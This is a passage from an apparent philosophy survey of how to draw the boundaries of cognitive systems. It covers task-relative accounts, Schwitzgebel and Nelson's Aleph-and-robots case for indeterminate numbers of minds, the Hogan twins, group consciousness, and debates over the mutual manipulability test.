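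Magnus shows that the description of a task can even settle whether there is a distributed cognitive system. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug. If the task is described as following the double-blind method, the trial is not distributed cognition on Magnus's account, because no single mind could follow a method that consists in keeping people ignorant of what others know. The task could also be described as finding out whether the drug works and is safe. A single mind could in principle do that, so the doctors, nurses, patients and numbered vials count as the distributed means of doing it.

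Magnus thinks both descriptions are true of the trial, but that the one about method misses the point because people use the method only to make the results reliable. The trial's purpose therefore gives a reason for choosing between tasks. Magnus adds that different descriptions can lead to conflicting judgments of how well a system is doing. Secrecy in a trial might be perfect even though the trial is too small to reveal anything about the drug.

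So the boundary is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of choice. We choose the task according to what we want to know. Once we have specified its input, its output and the period it covers, which things handled the relevant representations is a matter of fact. Nobody can make the locked-away whiteboard part of the calculation by deciding to include it. Giere takes a similar view of a larger question in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004). He says that whether such systems require a wider notion of mind is "not a straightforward factual question" but one about how best to build a theory of them.

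### The grounds of an ability

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, also make the boundary depend on the task, but they draw it around an ability rather than a single performance. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a tendency that appears under the right conditions, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it. Barack and Jaegle argue that an agent rarely has such a disposition alone, so intelligence belongs to the agent together with its context.

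To find out which system has a disposition, Barack and Jaegle ask whether a proposed system would fail at the task just as it stands. A battery, a wire and a socket will together light any bulb that someone screws in. None of the six smaller combinations will, so the disposition belongs to all three parts together. They call this the autofink test, after "fink", a philosopher's term for something that stops a disposition from showing itself just when it should. They argue that nothing can be its own fink, so if a system as it stands would prevent the result, either it lacks the disposition or we have left out some of its parts.

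Barack and Jaegle apply the test to variations on Otto. Without his notebook, Otto can still wander from his hotel to the Met, slowly and with wrong turns, because Manhattan's streets form a grid. Wotto, who has the same disease, has lost his phone on a hike and cannot find his way back to his car because the woods have no such order. They conclude that the grid is part of the system that can navigate. Davies and Michaelian's procedure would include only the signs and maps, not the grid, because a street does not represent anything.

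The test would also count oxygen as part of the system, since Otto cannot navigate without it. Barack and Jaegle therefore distinguish the internal grounds of a disposition, which are parts of the system that has it, from external grounds, which the system needs but which are not parts of it. For a given agent and type of task, the internal grounds are the parts that the smallest successful system requires and that are not present across types of task. Oxygen is an external ground because people need it for tennis and mathematics as well as navigation.

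This condition would also exclude the agent's brain, which is present across types of task. Barack and Jaegle avoid this by taking the agent as given and applying the condition only to its surroundings. That makes their account less useful for deciding whether the agent is a pilot or a crew, because we have to settle who the agent is before applying the account.

Strangely, the condition also implies that the more kinds of task Otto uses his notebook for, the more it resembles oxygen, and the weaker the case for counting it as part of the system. By Rupert's measure, contributing to many forms of behaviour strengthens that case. Both sides want to separate what is special to thinking from what is merely in the background, but Rupert is looking for one lasting system behind everything a person does, while Barack and Jaegle are looking for what makes a person good at one thing.

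To tell whether a ground is internal or external, we need to know how many types of task there are. Someone's reading glasses help with novels, maps and medicine labels. The glasses can be an internal ground if these are all one type of task, reading, but they become external if these are three types, because they are then present across types. Barack and Jaegle say that how to count types of task is an unresolved problem throughout the study of cognition. Two theorists may describe one task differently, and different tasks may have the same mathematical description. Barack and Jaegle take this to support their claim that intelligence is always relative to particular tasks. It may, but it also leaves their distinction between internal and external grounds without a firm basis.

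### Coordination and where tasks come from

Ric Sims replaces information flow with a more demanding relation. Sims's doctoral thesis, *Getting their acts together* (2022), proposes that a process belongs to a cognitive system if it plays a coordinating role there. Sims sets out two conditions for this role in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*. The process must keep track of how a task is going and trigger the next step at the right time, and it must respond when the task changes. On a building site, workers stop pouring concrete when it reaches a certain level and start on the walls when the concrete is dry. If it cracks, they have a new task. The state of the concrete results from their earlier work and guides what they do next. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy, a word coined for the way termites build their mounds.

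*Traces of thinking* (Sims, 2025) treats the internet differently from Davies and Michaelian's procedure. Sims considers someone who looks up a museum's address on a website and walks there. The website may prompt the walk, but it is outside the system because it does not change as the person gets closer. The blue dot on a phone's map moves as the person walks, so the case for including it is much stronger. By the same reasoning, the address in Otto's notebook would be outside, and so would the card of speeds in Hutchins's cockpit, which stays the same throughout the descent.

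Sims may not be entitled to exclude anything on these grounds. Under the thesis, coordination is sufficient for belonging, so something without it may still belong for another reason. To rule out the website, Sims has to treat coordination as necessary too. That seems too strict, since a store can be essential to remembering something without keeping track of anything.

Sims's more useful contribution is an account of where tasks come from. Davies and Michaelian let the investigator choose the task, whereas Sims holds that evolution, training and social norms give some systems tasks of their own, which they can perform well or badly. An oil droplet can get through a maze in the right chemical conditions, but it has no task, because nothing in its history depended on its doing so.

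The same idea helps to decide when two agents make up a larger system. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* leaves a trail of slime as it searches for food, and tends to avoid slime it meets later. Some researchers regard the trail as an external memory. If two slime moulds share a dish, each avoids the other's trail as it does its own, and Matt Sims and Julian Kiverstein have suggested that the trail is then a memory belonging to the pair. Ric Sims disagrees because the pair has no common task. If one slime mould fails to find food, there is more for the other. Termites do have a common task, because they are all in danger if the colony fails to build its mound. In both cases one organism leaves a trace and another responds to it, so an observer who mapped only the flow of information could not tell the two cases apart.

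Relying on tasks that have a history would make the boundary depend less on what an investigator happens to ask, but there are often several such tasks at once. In Sims's own example of a roundabout, each driver is trying to reach a particular exit, while the whole arrangement of road, rules and drivers serves to keep traffic moving. A car's signal is an output if we are explaining how its driver reaches the exit, but internal if we are explaining how traffic keeps moving.

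## The view that the number of minds can be indeterminate

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, argue that some possible systems have no definite number of minds. If they are right, there would be no answer to whether a message in such a system passes between two minds or within one, even if we knew everything about how data moves through it. Dror and Harnad assume instead that we can in principle count thinkers, even if we sometimes miscount them. The number of drivers on a roundabout is also not in doubt, though whether a car's signal is internal may depend on the task.

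### One computer and 200 robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson adapt their main example from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet, in constant contact by satellite with ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots, named A1 to J20, on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers could think and be conscious much like people, and that this depends on how a system processes information. The number of minds then depends on where the processing happens and how closely the parts are connected.

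| Where the processing happens | What the signals are like | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| All in Aleph | Raw data from the robots' cameras and microphones | 1 |
| All in the robots | Messages that Aleph only relays | 200 |
| In Aleph and the robots | Thin, so the receiver has to process them heavily before they affect what it does | 201 |
| In Aleph and the robots | Fast and rich, with direct access to the centres that control thought and movement | 1 |

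Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the case between the last two rows, where the connections are fast, rich and direct, but not quite enough so to make the system clearly a single mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also mention other possible counts, such as ten minds (one for each platoon) or 202 (if the whole system has a mind in addition to those of Aleph and the robots).

Suppose platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots estimate that 50% of the flowers are blue, and four estimate 70%. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure of 50%. It could instead weight each figure by the share of robots that reported it:

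0.50 × 16/20 + 0.70 × 4/20 = 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54, or 54% blue.

Or it could keep both figures, with 80% confidence in the first and 20% in the second. If Aleph settles on 50% and sends that figure back, the 180 robots in the other platoons learn something new, and it confirms the estimate of 16 robots in platoon A. The other four may drop their own estimate or compromise on 60%.

The arithmetic does not determine how many minds there are, since a newspaper editor could combine twenty reporters' estimates in the same way. How directly the signals act on the robots matters more. Suppose A1 forms a plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, and Aleph sends it a plan to pick another, with a strength of 2.6. The stronger plan controls A1's hand, regardless of its source, which makes Aleph seem less like an adviser and more like another part of A1's mind.

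The robots' memories raise the same difficulty. Some are stored inside the robots, while others are records in a cabin or writing on the robots' bodies that the rest of the platoon can read. When platoon A supplies a memory, Aleph may be unable to tell reliably which of these sources it came from, and may process it the same way regardless. The case resembles Otto's notebook, except that we knew whose notebook that was. If A2 reads a note on A1's back, the note could be a mind's reminder to itself or a message from one mind to another.

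### Neither introspection nor communication

Introspection is a process by which a mind represents its own states, so a process that represents another mind's states is not introspection, however fast or reliable it is.

Suppose A3 is one of the robots that saw 70% blue, and Aleph's correction should have lowered A3's estimate to 60%. The correction may have gone wrong, so Aleph asks A3 for its current estimate, and A3 answers 60%. Aleph's query is introspection if Aleph and A3 are parts of one mind, and communication if they are two minds. If it is indeterminate whether they are one mind or two, the query is neither determinately introspection nor determinately communication.

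In the three-program example, a label depends on the grouping but is definite once the grouping is chosen. A3's reply is internal to the grouping of Aleph and A3, and an input to Aleph taken alone. The indeterminacy is about which of these groupings is a mind. The number of minds is still not arbitrary, since we could not make the system one mind by describing it as one.

The indeterminacy affects only some of the system's data. Data that A3 computes and does not transmit is internal to any mind that includes A3, and light from the flowers is external however many minds there are. It is unclear whether data that passes between Aleph and the robots, or from one robot to another, is internal or external.

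If instead the whole system and each of its members definitely have minds, Aleph's query is communication between two members and can also be part of how the larger mind introspects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine the robots' answers combining into a state in which the larger mind represents the disagreement within platoon A, perhaps feeling it as ambivalence.

### Joining minds a little at a time

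The main argument that such borderline cases are possible starts with a system that clearly has 201 minds. We strengthen the connections in tiny steps until the system clearly has one mind. It would be surprising if a single step took it from 201 minds to one, so there should be cases in between where the number is indeterminate.

The system need not go from 201 minds to one all at once, of course. An engineer could join A1 to Aleph first, then A2, and so on, reducing the number by one each time. But each robot would still join gradually, so the difficulty would arise 200 times. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, use a simpler case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time. They list four possibilities:

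1. The number of conscious subjects stays the same throughout, and is not zero.
2. There are no conscious subjects at any stage.
3. The number changes suddenly.
4. The number changes gradually.

They set aside the first two, which would suit someone who thinks that every collection of things is conscious, or that nothing is. The third requires a single connection to turn two subjects into one, although the brains before and after it are almost identical, so they prefer the fourth. They add that their opponents have to rule out unclear cases in every possible way of joining any two minds, whereas one unclear case would be enough to support their own view. This makes their view easier to defend, but it also means that indeterminate minds could be possible and still never exist.

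Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument also depends on their assumption that some questions about borderline cases have no correct answer. Some philosophers think instead that vague words have exact boundaries we can never discover, so that a particular grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. On this view, the tiny steps show only that we could not find the point where two minds become one.

An indeterminate number of subjects is different from a fractional one. If a system were exactly 0.3589 of a conscious subject, its number would be fractional but definite. The 2025 paper defends only the claim that at least one of the two, indeterminate or fractional numbers, is possible. It also advises against describing a system between one and 201 as 101 subjects, because that would make it sound like 101 ordinary people.

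All this assumes that functional connection determines how many minds there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not prove this, but they argue that most scientifically minded theories of consciousness leave room for similar cases. On global workspace theories, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many other processes to use. It is unclear whether reaching 85% of those processes would be enough, or how many subjects there would be if some information reached only one cluster of processes and some only another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson name integrated information theory as an exception, because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects.

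### Ways to keep a whole number

Someone could deny that connection determines the number of persons and count bodies instead, which gives 201 however closely the robots and Aleph are connected. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that this is wrong, because they are interested in persons as thinkers. One can also argue against it from Dror and Harnad's concession that a robot with some of its machinery outside its casing could have one mind in a wider body. If a body includes whatever works together to produce mental states, we cannot count bodies until we know how closely the parts are connected, and the argument from tiny steps applies again.

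Another opponent accepts that connection matters but expects the change to be sudden. Water cools with little visible change until it freezes at 0 °C, and a beam bends under a growing load until it snaps. One more connection might similarly make the robots work in a very different way. This could be true of many systems, and engineers could test for it, because such a change would affect how the system perceives, remembers and acts. But to guarantee a whole number of minds, the change would have to occur in every possible system of this kind, at exactly the point where that number changes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason to expect that, and they added in 2025 that even freezing involves intermediate states when examined closely enough.

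The objection closest to Harnad's position is that facts about experience are sharp even when everything else changes smoothly. Either it feels like something to be A1 or it does not, so the number of centres of experience must be a whole number. Anyone who makes this objection must accept that a tiny difference in connection can make a large difference to the number of minds. Two systems could process information and report on themselves almost identically, even though one contained 201 streams of experience and the other contained one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible. But anyone who thinks, as Harnad does, that the problem of other minds is insoluble should not be surprised that such a difference would be undetectable.

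Many people also find it inconceivable that two experiences could be only partly joined. We can imagine one person tasting a cake while remembering a childhood town, or one person tasting the cake and another remembering the town, but nothing in between. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine such a case is contradictory, because it asks us to imagine, in a single unified experience, what it is like for experiences not to be fully unified. This answers the objection well, but it gives us no reason to think that partly joined experiences exist.

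In the comments on *New Paper in Draft* (2023), the blog post where Schwitzgebel announced the Aleph paper, readers suggested other ways of counting minds. One proposed that the robots are one individual as long as they all intend to be part of it. But the singers in a choir can all intend to be part of the choir without becoming one mind. Another reader suggested checking whether each robot pursues its own interests or those of the whole, but pointed out that soldiers sometimes die for their country.

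### A box that two robots share

Schwitzgebel and Nelson give another case against sharp facts about experience. Suppose most of A1's and A2's thinking happens in a box that hovers between them and is closely connected to both. The box produces experiences β, γ and δ. A1's own processors produce α, and A2's produce ε. A1 therefore experiences α, β, γ and δ, while A2 experiences β, γ, δ and ε.

Anyone who insists on a whole number will probably count two minds. Either the two minds share β, γ and δ, or each has its own exactly similar set. If they share them, we have to give up the usual assumption that when α occurs together with β, and β together with ε, α occurs together with ε. If each has its own set, the box produces every experience twice just because it is connected to two robots.

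Now suppose a switch turns off α and ε, so that A1's and A2's experiences match completely.

| | The two minds become one | They remain two |
|---|---|---|
| They shared the same experiences | A small change in experience changes the number of minds | Two minds have exactly the same experiences, and nothing in their experience distinguishes them |
| Each had its own matching set | A small change in experience changes the number of minds, and pairs of separate experiences merge | The same processors produce two identical sets of experiences |

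The case is more striking if all 200 robots share 999,999 experiences from the box and each has just one of its own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. On the view that they become one mind, repeatedly flipping the switch would change the number of minds between 200 and one while hardly changing what any robot experienced.

The 2025 paper suggests how those who think that the experiences are shared could keep the number of minds determinate. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are definitely two sets, despite their overlap. Removing 1 from the first and 4 from the second leaves only one set, {2, 3}, and this sudden change is not strange. If a mind is a set of experiences that occur together, flipping the switch could likewise turn two minds into one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that this method would count two subjects when a million experiences are shared and each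 subject has just one coloured dot of its own, even though the system works almost exactly like a single subject. This makes the method inconvenient, but it does not show that the number is indeterminate. Their better reply is that the method fails if it is unclear whether two experiences occur together, because the sets would then have no definite members.

### Twins with linked brains

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in 2006, are twins joined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which passes on signals from most of the senses. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, relied on documentaries and newspaper articles about them because nobody had published a thorough scientific report. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Krista dislikes ketchup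 and tries to stop Tatiana from eating it because she can taste it too. Tatiana can also move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg.

The twins have different personalities and sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Cochrane accepts that a sceptic could explain all this without supposing two separate consciousnesses, and finds better evidence in what each girl thinks she can do. If only Krista can move a certain leg, she probably has a feeling of control over it that Tatiana lacks. Cochrane therefore considers a single unified consciousness unlikely, though possible, and asks whether two minds share some experiences or merely have matching ones. When the twins had a headache and an interviewer asked which of them got it, Tatiana answered, "both of us". If two minds shared one headache, counting headaches would give the wrong number of minds.

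Cochrane argues that no practical test could settle whether the girls share one experience or have two similar ones, because their reports could match perfectly either way. In principle, a scientist could try to change the quality of one girl's experience without changing the other's. If this worked, there would be two experiences. But the test would require much finer control over the brain than neuroscientists have.

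Cochrane still thinks that the twins probably share some experiences. When something hurts Krista's right arm, her brain processes the pain as far as the thalamus before Tatiana's brain receives the signal. Cochrane holds that each aspect of a conscious experience is located where the brain processes it, because copying everything to a second place would be wasteful. The aspects processed before the signal crosses would then belong to both girls' experience. Some theories imply that nothing at this early stage is conscious. Cochrane replies that the process that makes an experience conscious may happen somewhere other than where its content is located. That may be so, but the wastefulness of copying is weak evidence about how two such unusual brains work.

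The twins have also said they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same time. Two people choosing independently and at random would match only about once in a thousand tries, so repeated success would show that the twins were exchanging information. But it would not show whether one girl was hearing from her sister or introspecting a thought they shared.

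Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the number of minds here may be neither one nor two. Cochrane describes two definite subjects whose experiences overlap, which does not require their number to be indeterminate. The twins' case is better evidence that minds may overlap than that their number may be indeterminate. Other possible cases include people with multiple personalities, split-brain patients, and octopuses, whose arms work partly independently of their heads. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) also ask whether some kinds of animal normally have more than one conscious individual in each body.

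### The United States and a committee of three

Groups of people are much less closely connected than the Hogan twins, but Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that a group may have a mind of its own. Materialists think matter is conscious when organised in the right way. Most of them also accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be. Schwitzgebel describes squid-like aliens whose thinking is spread over a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light, and mammoth-like ones with ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of nerve cells. If these creatures could be conscious, a system can be conscious even when its parts are physically separate or are themselves animals. The United States also processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, responds to threats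 and monitors itself, and Schwitzgebel thinks it does so at least as well as a rabbit.

A rough calculation gives the United States about as many connections as a human brain. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, that also gives 10^14 connections. Schwitzgebel recognises that quantity alone is not enough, since a huge download would not make a computer conscious, so the argument rests mainly on what the country does with the information.

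Hilary Putnam tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain. Ned Block objected that, under this rule, you would stop being conscious if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even if you behaved exactly as before. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule that excludes groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel replies, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, that this rule may not exclude all existing groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and seems ad hoc.

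A more promising objection, which David Chalmers has suggested but not endorsed, is that the country's abilities may come mostly from what individual people can do and only slightly from how they interact. Schwitzgebel answers that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain may likewise account for most of its ability to see a snake. But a rabbit's visual system, unlike a person, cannot hold a conversation, so the objection still has some force.

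Schwitzgebel also rejects Andy Clark's suggestion that consciousness requires fast, synchronised signals, because a planet-sized alien might think very slowly. A reader of *New Paper in Draft* noticed some tension between this and the Aleph paper, where speed helps to determine whether there is one mind. The two papers are consistent if slow communication can support a group's mind without merging the minds of its members. But then a system of 201 slowly communicating minds might also have a 202nd, the group's own, and the starting point of the argument from tiny steps would be less clear than it looks.

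Indeterminacy would make one consequence of the argument easier to accept. If the United States is conscious, it is hard to see why Luxembourg, Microsoft or Delaware would not be too. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that consciousness may fade gradually as groups become less like a single connected mind, so we don't have to find the smallest conscious group.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a milder view of group consciousness. *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2019) illustrates it with a group of three deciding whether a product works, whether people will buy it and whether the company can afford to make it.

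| | It works | People will buy it | The company can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | no |
| Second member | yes | no | yes |
| Third member | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

If the group decides each question by majority, it accepts all three claims, although no member accepts all three. On Pettit's view, the group can hold this position as a group. He compares a group agent to a statue, which is the same as its molecules in one respect and different in another. Schwitzgebel asks what would make the group's belief conscious. If it is conscious only because the members consciously support its parts, there are still three streams of experience, but if the group has an experience of accepting all three claims together, there are four. The votes are consistent with either answer, so a disagreement between the group's position and its members' beliefs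 does not by itself add a mind.

### Who promises and how many die

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the number of minds matters because the number of persons usually depends on it. If A3 makes a promise, either A3 alone or the whole system may have made it. If Aleph tells A3 to throw itself into a volcano and A3 obeys, the act could be one person's suicide at another's command, or it could be more like a person giving up a limb.

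If someone destroys the whole system, the number of deaths may also be indeterminate, which is different from being unknown. If we knew that there was either one person or 201, and thought these equally likely, the expected number of deaths would be (1 + 201)/2 = 101. But if the number is indeterminate, there is no unknown fact to assign probabilities to. Someone who could save either the system or a ship with fifty people would then have no obvious way to compare them.

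Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises a similar problem for adding up the welfare of all minds. If China had a mind, we would have to decide whether China without one of its citizens was another mind with its own moral weight. Rethink Priorities' *do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An animal with several conscious subjects in its brain might deserve more weight when we decide how to spend resources, but the paper recommends not acting on that possibility for now.

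Promises may be easier to handle than deaths. Companies already have rules about who can make commitments for them, and Aleph's robots could have similar rules. If A3 promised to deliver some flowers and was then destroyed, the rules could require A4 to deliver them, whether or not A3 and A4 belonged to one mind. Blame is harder to assign by agreement. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* discusses an argument that only something conscious can have a mind, and that only something with a mind can be accountable. If that is right, a rule could make the whole system responsible for delivering the flowers, but could not make it deserve blame for failing to do so.

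## Whether a causal or statistical test can find the boundary

Some philosophers and scientists have proposed experiments or calculations to locate a system's boundary, which could help settle disputes about groups, tools and minds. Most of these tests can separate a system's parts from its surroundings only after someone has specified an activity, a starting point or a set of variables, and that choice often decides the result.

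### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver developed the mutual manipulability test to describe how neuroscientists find out which parts of the brain belong to the mechanism for an ability. Kaplan (2012) applied the test to extended cognition in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*. The test is attractive because it doesn't require a definition of cognition, which the two sides have never agreed on.

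Let ψ be the activity we want to explain and φ the state of something that may be part of its mechanism. The test has two conditions:

- **Bottom-up:** when an experimenter sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁), or some probability distribution over such values.
- **Top-down:** when an experimenter sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value f(ψ₁), or some probability distribution over such values.

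In both cases the intervention has to be ideal, which means that it affects the second variable only by way of the first.

Kaplan illustrates the test with research on touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues engaged monkeys' ability to sense vibration by vibrating their skin, and found neurons that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues changed the activity of those neurons to see how it affected the ability. They trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of the neurons. The monkeys judged as well as before.

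The test also excludes things that affect an activity but are not affected by it. People reach inaccurately when experimenters double or halve the force of gravity, but reaching for a cup does not change gravity. A gecko grips better on a surface with higher surface energy, but its grip does not change the surface, so Kaplan places the surface outside the gripping mechanism. A tuna, however, makes small vortices with its tail and uses them to swim faster. Because the vortices and the swimming affect each other, Kaplan counts the vortices as part of the mechanism, but he excludes the large ocean currents that the fish cannot alter.

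Kaplan regards this test as an advance on criteria based on the density of interaction, such as Hutchins's. A toaster depends heavily on its electricity supply, but the generator isn't part of the toaster. However, the new test may not exclude the generator either. Switching on the toaster slightly increases the load on the generator, and a higher voltage makes darker toast, so each affects the other.

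The test also can't justify excluding anything if its two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Kaplan presents them. He warns that something may be a component even if it fails them, yet he excludes gravity and the gecko's wall because they fail the top-down condition.

Otto's notebook seems to pass the bottom-up condition, because if someone changes "53rd Street" to "56th Street", Otto goes to the wrong place. For the top-down condition, Kaplan expects that giving Otto memory tasks would lead him to rewrite his notes. This is true when Otto is keeping a record, but when he looks up the museum's address, the writing stays the same and only the open page changes. Whether the notebook passes therefore depends on which activity we choose and which feature of the notebook we measure.

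We can also apply the test to a member of a group, although Kaplan does not. If the recorder on a ship's bridge writes 134 degrees instead of 143, the plotter draws the line in a different place. If the team starts to fix the ship's position every minute instead of every three minutes, the recorder writes three times as many bearings. The recorder is therefore part of the team's mechanism. The lighthouse is not part of it, because moving the lighthouse would change the result, but plotting the ship's position never moves the lighthouse.

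This result agrees with Hutchins, but we reached it by starting with the team's activity. Suppose we start with the plotter's activity instead. A wrong bearing from the recorder still changes the line, and a plotter who has to draw more lines still asks the recorder for more bearings. By the same test, the recorder is part of the mechanism for the plotter's thinking. Because the experiments are the same in both cases, we cannot use them to determine whether the system is a team or a single plotter whose mind includes the recorder.

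### Whether an experiment can establish parthood

Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that the test presupposes the boundary it is meant to find. They discuss an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. People usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, apparently once for its colour and again for its position, rather than looking once and remembering both. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the mechanism, since the task produces the movements and preventing them changes the performance.

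Baumgartner and Wilutzky point out that Craver's original test also required a component's activity to take place within the region of space and time that the whole activity occupies, a condition Kaplan left out. In the blocks case, the two sides disagree about whether the eye movements lie within the cognitive process or only feed it information.

A more technical objection concerns the top-down condition. Baumgartner and Wilutzky assume, as most people in the debate do, that a mental process is not identical to its physical parts but cannot change unless at least one of them changes too. Anything that changes the process must then also change at least one of its parts directly. Nobody can change the whole first and then see what happens to the part, so an ideal top-down intervention is impossible. This applies to neurons as much as to eye movements. Taken strictly, the test therefore implies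 that thinking has no parts, inside or outside the head. Kistler (2025) examines two proposals for avoiding this objection in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*.

One remedy is to allow interventions that affect a process and its parts at the same time. But we can't tell whether an intervention does this unless we already know what the process consists of. For example, two people who accept every measurement Ballard made can disagree about what fixing a person's gaze does during block copying. One, who thinks the process includes the eye movements, will say it changes the whole process and one of its parts, while the other, who thinks the process is confined to the brain, will say it changes one of the causes of the process.

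The measurements also fit a third account, in which the experimenter's instructions separately cause the thinking and the eye movements, and neither is part of the other. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can show that something is not part of a process, by changing the two independently, but can never prove that it is. Researchers have to choose between the accounts on other grounds. Treating the movements as part of the process explains why nobody has managed to separate the two, while the common-cause account is simpler because it involves fewer relations. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to favour whichever advantage supports its view.

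An experiment cannot conclusively prove that something is part of a mechanism, and scientists rarely need it to. If no experiment can prove that the visual cortex is part of the mechanism of seeing, then the lack of such proof for a notebook is no special reason to exclude it. The objection about presupposition is harder to answer, because the disagreement is about what the process includes.

Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, defends the test by rejecting the sharp division between causing something and being part of it. In many systems, two processes continually change each other at the same time, and Kirchhoff holds that such causes can also be constituents. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *Diachronic Constitution*, develop this into an account of parts and wholes that unfold over time. On this account, a system's fast, small-scale processes together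 produce its slower, large-scale behaviour, so there is no need to find a single moment at which the parts make up the whole.

On this view, detecting causes is no longer a weakness of the test. The tuna and its vortices fit the account well, and so might two pilots in conversation. Otto's notebook fits less well, since it mostly lies unchanged in his pocket. But continual two-way influence is common, and it does not always make a system worth calling a mind. Two rival shopkeepers who keep adjusting their prices to each other's also fit the account, but we would still need a reason to regard the market they belong to as a cognitive system.

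### Arms, eyes and gestures

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, thinks the test can survive these objections but includes too much. In her view, Craver's condition about space and time does not beg the question, because it is only one requirement. A mouse's digestion takes place in the same region as its search for the way out of a maze, but digestion isn't part of the mechanism for finding the way.

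She restores the condition because without it the test cannot distinguish parts from ordinary causes. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, yet neither is part of the other. She also divides the activity into phases, which avoids the impossible intervention on the whole activity. In the block-copying experiment, an early phase, such as looking at the pattern, affects the eye movements, which affect a later phase.

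But arm movements also pass the repaired test. Participants cannot copy the pattern if someone holds their arms, and their arms move differently if the pattern changes. Similarly, lips would be part of the mechanism for speaking, and legs part of the mechanism for finding a museum. Krickel accepts that these are parts of the mechanisms for the behaviour, but does not accept that they show anything interesting about the mind. Almost any behaviour involves a body, so extension becomes trivial.

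Krickel's remedy is to look at the general ability that an experiment is meant to study. Copying blocks is one way of testing short-term memory, but participants could also tell a computer where to put each block, which would require their memories but not their arms. Krickel calls a part cognitive only if it belongs to the mechanism however the ability is tested. She leaves open whether eye movements qualify, because it is unclear whether blindfolded people could do the task by touch.

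Gestures are a more promising case. People gesture when they talk on the phone, talk to themselves or speak in the dark, so gestures are not only for a listener's benefit. People also gesture more as a problem gets harder, and solve fewer problems when they are not allowed to gesture. Krickel suggests that gestures may be a cognitive part of solving spatial problems, though showing this would require checking every way of testing that ability. Gestures could still be irrelevant to other abilities.

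Like Rupert's measure, this remedy favours parts that contribute in many situations. It gives an odd result for a navigation team. Near land, the team needs an observer, a recorder and a plotter, but in open water one person can track the ship's position. If both situations test the same ability, only the person who works alone in open water is needed in both. The rule that removes arms from the mind would then remove most of the sailors from the team. We could avoid this by treating navigation near land as a separate ability, but then the boundary would depend on how we count abilities, as it did with Barack and Jaegle's types of task.

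### Between an input and an output

In a later paper, *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022), Gillett, Whyte, Kaplan and colleagues concede that it was never clear what it meant to intervene on an activity as a whole. They adopt a revised test from *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021), in which the activity has an input, ψ_in, and an output, ψ_out, and its parts lie on the causal path between them. In a top-down experiment, the researcher supplies the input, checks that the output follows and looks for changes in the possible part. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher changes the possible part and looks for a change in the output.

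This avoids the technical objection, because nobody has to change a whole activity independently of its parts. In the block experiment, the inputs are the instructions, the pattern and the start signal, and the output is the participant's performance. Each intervention has its effect along an ordinary causal path.

Research on fish shows that a test's result can depend on which output is chosen. Black surfperch produce vortices that push them forwards, while those of bluegill sunfish mostly point sideways and provide little thrust. In another experiment, researchers put fish among artificial vortices. The fish did not swim faster, but they kept up their performance with less muscular effort. This experiment therefore shows no effect of the vortices if ψ_out is swimming speed, but a clear effect if ψ_out is the effort required to maintain a speed.

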